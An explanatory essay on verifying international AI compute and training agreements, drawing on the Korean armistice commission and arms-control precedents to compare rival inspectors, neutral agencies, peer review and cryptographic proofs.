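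The commission also had ten mobile teams to investigate suspected violations, but its four members had one vote each, and a tie prevented any action, as a British minister explained in a 1954 reply recorded in Hansard. The Polish and Czechoslovak members blocked requests to investigate whether the communist side was holding South Korean prisoners of war and forcing them to serve in its armies. Even after a team had investigated, the two members could prevent an agreed report.

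In October 1953 the UN Command asked for an inspection of the airfield at Uiju, where it suspected that North Korea had received fighter aircraft in crates after the armistice. After some delay, a team found many new combat aircraft there but, according to Jonsson, no crates. The Swiss member asked to see the airfield's flight records to establish when the aircraft had arrived, but the base commander refused. The Czechoslovak members wanted to report that the aircraft had been there during the war. Sweden and Switzerland would not sign this, so the commission sent no report.

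When North Korea and China accused the UN Command of obstructing the North Korean Red Cross at prison camps in the South, the commission again could not agree on what its team had found. From April 1954, the inspectors faced restrictions in the South similar to those in the North.

The lack of a verdict gave North Korea's defenders an argument. In a United Nations debate, one delegate dismissed the charge that North Korea had illegally brought in combat aircraft, on the grounds that evidence from the commission had not supported it. But members chosen by North Korea and its ally had helped prevent the commission from reporting on Uiju.

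Sweden and Switzerland came to favour abolishing the commission. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of the Army to the Commander in Chief* records that they preferred to give its armistice work to the Military Armistice Commission, where officers from the two opposing sides met directly. The Americans doubted that this would succeed. On 31 May 1956 the UN Command suspended the inspection rules, although the armistice did not allow it to do so alone. The last teams left the ports within two weeks.

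American and Soviet inspectors under the INF Treaty avoided this kind of deadlock by signing reports of what they had counted and measured, while each government drew its own conclusions. Rivals in an AI agreement could do the same. If the agreement instead required both of them to endorse a finding of guilt, inspectors would still have a 22.5% chance of detecting a violation, but the host could block an official verdict by refusing to sign.

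Two governments do not need to agree on whether a violation occurred if each is free to respond as it sees fit. But if the agreement obliges other countries to stop selling chips to a violator, someone has to decide whether there was a violation. Rival inspectors can supply evidence, but they cannot make a decision that both sides will accept.

### When both rivals want to cheat

Outsiders have good reason to believe a rival that reports no violation, because it would have gained from finding one. The report loses much of its value if both states are secretly breaking the limit. Even without a pact, each may keep quiet about what it has seen because an accusation would invite one in return, while other countries go on obeying the limit.

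Suppose outsiders initially think there is a 10% chance that a host is cheating, and that inspections would catch it 54% of the time. If they trust the rival to report what it finds, a clean report lowers their estimate to about 5%. If they instead think there is a 50% chance that a cheating host's rival is also cheating and will keep quiet, the same report lowers their estimate only to 7.5%. Better inspections cannot solve this problem, because even if inspectors never missed a violation, half of the cheating hosts would still get a clean report, and the estimate would stay above 5%.

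An accusation is unconvincing for the opposite reason. If a rival also accused one in five innocent hosts, by mistake or out of malice, outsiders who heard an accusation should put the chance of cheating at about 23%. This is one reason Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a neutral secretariat.

Mutual inspection is therefore most convincing to outsiders when the two states are hostile, but hostile states are also more likely to stop admitting each other's inspectors, as Russia did. Friendly states can keep inspections going for decades, but outsiders may then want a third party to check as well, as the IAEA does for Euratom and ABACC.

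Harack and colleagues mention peer certification, an arrangement between rival inspection and a neutral auditor. States send groups of experts to examine one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering, already do. A wider group makes collusion harder. If experts from five states joined a visit, and each state independently had a 50% chance of keeping quiet about a violation, all five would keep quiet about 3% of the time. Each state would need the right to publish its findings alone, or the group could end up like the Korean commission.

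Harack and colleagues take no position on whether AI verification needs an international institution. They think institutions are most useful when three or more states have to follow complicated procedures together. States also have to choose whether to inspect companies directly or to check that the companies' national regulators do so. Inspecting states will probably prefer direct inspection because it gives them more reliable information, but host states will probably prefer to keep a regulator in between because it can protect their most valuable secrets.

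### What a proof would do better than a person

A cryptographic proof has advantages over human inspectors because it can protect secrets, check a computation exactly and run without people. Inspectors cannot protect secrets in the same way, because nobody can erase what they remember. A rival's inspectors are an especially serious risk because their government would like to know the secrets.

Inspectors can get closer to the exactness of a proof by repeating a random sample of the host's work, as Baker and colleagues suggest. Here the host would have to falsify about 1% of its work to hide the run. If it divided a year's work into 10,000 equal pieces, the inspectors would have to repeat 300 of them for a 95% chance of catching a false one. That would take 3% of the host's computing, more than a single one of its 40 data centres provides. A smaller violation would be harder to catch this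 way, but a valid proof would cover every piece.

A state could also check proofs at any hour without visas, flights or escorts. In 2022 Russia complained that travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States, a problem that would not arise with proofs. For now this advantage is mostly theoretical, since nobody can yet produce such proofs for the training of a large model. Harack and colleagues also doubted in 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs could answer every question an AI agreement might raise, though they thought rapid progress could overturn many of their conclusions.

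Even if the check were fully automated, the two states would still argue about who controls the tests. In an example from Harack and colleagues, the inspecting state secretly tests whether the host's model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The result might reveal a weakness in the host's armed forces and have nothing to do with the agreement. The host could ask for a second program to examine the tests, but then somebody would have to examine that program, and so on. Harack and colleagues compare this to the old political question of who watches the watchers.

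They suggest several partial remedies. The inspecting state could commit to its tests cryptographically before it learned how the host would check them, so that an inspector who then refused a harmless check would look suspicious. Several groups could write checking programs separately and compare the results. Each rival might also show experts from neutral states more of its secret material than it would show the other. These experts would have a smaller job than the IAEA's, since they would examine the tests while others inspected the data centres.

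### What a proof needs someone to see

A proof covers only the runs that the host declares, so valid proofs of permitted runs do not rule out an undeclared forbidden one. To rule that out, the inspecting state has to know how much computing the host could have done and account for nearly all of it.

That requires a very accurate count of the chips. If the host has 800,000 declared chips and the count misses 1% of them, the 8,000 uncounted chips can complete a run at the limit in a year. People also have to check the recording equipment and search for undeclared sites.

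Inspectors would need to check the hardware more than once, because AI chips break down often. Harack and colleagues note that an operator may want to replace a faulty chip quickly, but that doing so without an inspector watching could compromise the verification. If 5% of the chips failed each year, the host would have to replace 40,000 annually. Even if it saved the replacements for one weekly visit to each site, inspectors would have to make 2,080 visits a year.

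If the equipment could show that broken chips were really off, the host could instead switch them off and replace them every three months. That would leave at most 1.25% of the chips out of use but require 160 visits a year, almost nine times the 18 the agreement allows. A more automated system could therefore bring more foreigners into the host's data centres than occasional inspections would, though they would mostly watch technicians change parts.

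### Which combinations could work

Rival inspectors could replace a neutral auditor in some agreements, but they could replace cryptographic proof only where the two states do not need to know exactly what the chips computed. Most agreements would need a combination of these methods.

| Combination | Agreement it would suit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rival inspectors who sign factual reports | A limit on chips or new data centres between two states | They see what the host could compute, not what it did |
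| Rival inspectors, with machines that check encrypted records | A limit on training between two states | Much of the equipment does not exist yet |
| Rival inspectors, with an agency that makes its own checks | A limit that two leading states want others to accept | The host has to admit more outsiders |
| An agency with remote monitoring and its own inspectors | A treaty among many states | Leading states may not trust it with their secrets |
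| Experts from several states who review national regulators | A promise to regulate companies or report incidents | A government may protect its own companies |

The first combination could start soonest. Inspectors can count chips without reading code, and two governments that want only to reassure each other do not need a verdict that convinces anyone else. It would work best if the agreement restricted things inspectors can see, for example by banning fast connections between groups of chips.

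For a limit on training, the second combination would divide the work sensibly, with the rival's people checking the building, the wiring and the repairs, and machines examining the secret records. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could also gradually move some of their computing to jointly checked data centres on neutral ground. If each state moved ten of its 40 sites, the 18 visits would cover 60% of those left at home, and the chance of detecting one violation there would rise from 22.5% to 30%. States would also have a stronger reason to stay in the agreement, because if they left they would risk losing the chips they had placed abroad.

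An additional agency would be worth its cost if the two states wanted other countries to accept the same limit. Suppose it visited six sites a year in each country, chosen without advice from either rival. If the rivals were hiding each other's violations, the agency would have a 7.5% chance of catching a violation at one site in a year, and a 32% chance over five years if the violation continued. Those odds are poor, but without the agency, inspections would give outsiders no chance of learning about the violation.

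For a treaty among many states, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that relies mainly on remote monitoring. It would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud use, and send inspectors when something looked unusual. In their data, institutional inspectors already use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors do. However, governments and companies would supply much of the new organisation's data, so a host could falsify some of it. The organisation would also have to revise its procedures continually, since AI changes on a cycle of six to 24 months.

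Chennery and colleagues used the same data but would start with bilateral oversight between governments and AI companies while preparing for an international inspectorate. This order seems more realistic for the United States and China, which have only just begun to discuss AI incidents. Experts from several countries could later review each national regulator's work.

Such reviews would help only if governments kept funding their regulators and supporting them against the companies they inspect. Foreign experts can report that a regulator has too few staff, but only the regulator's own government can hire more. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), whose full database covers 128 arms control agreements, considers domestic politics the main constraint on whether commitments last.
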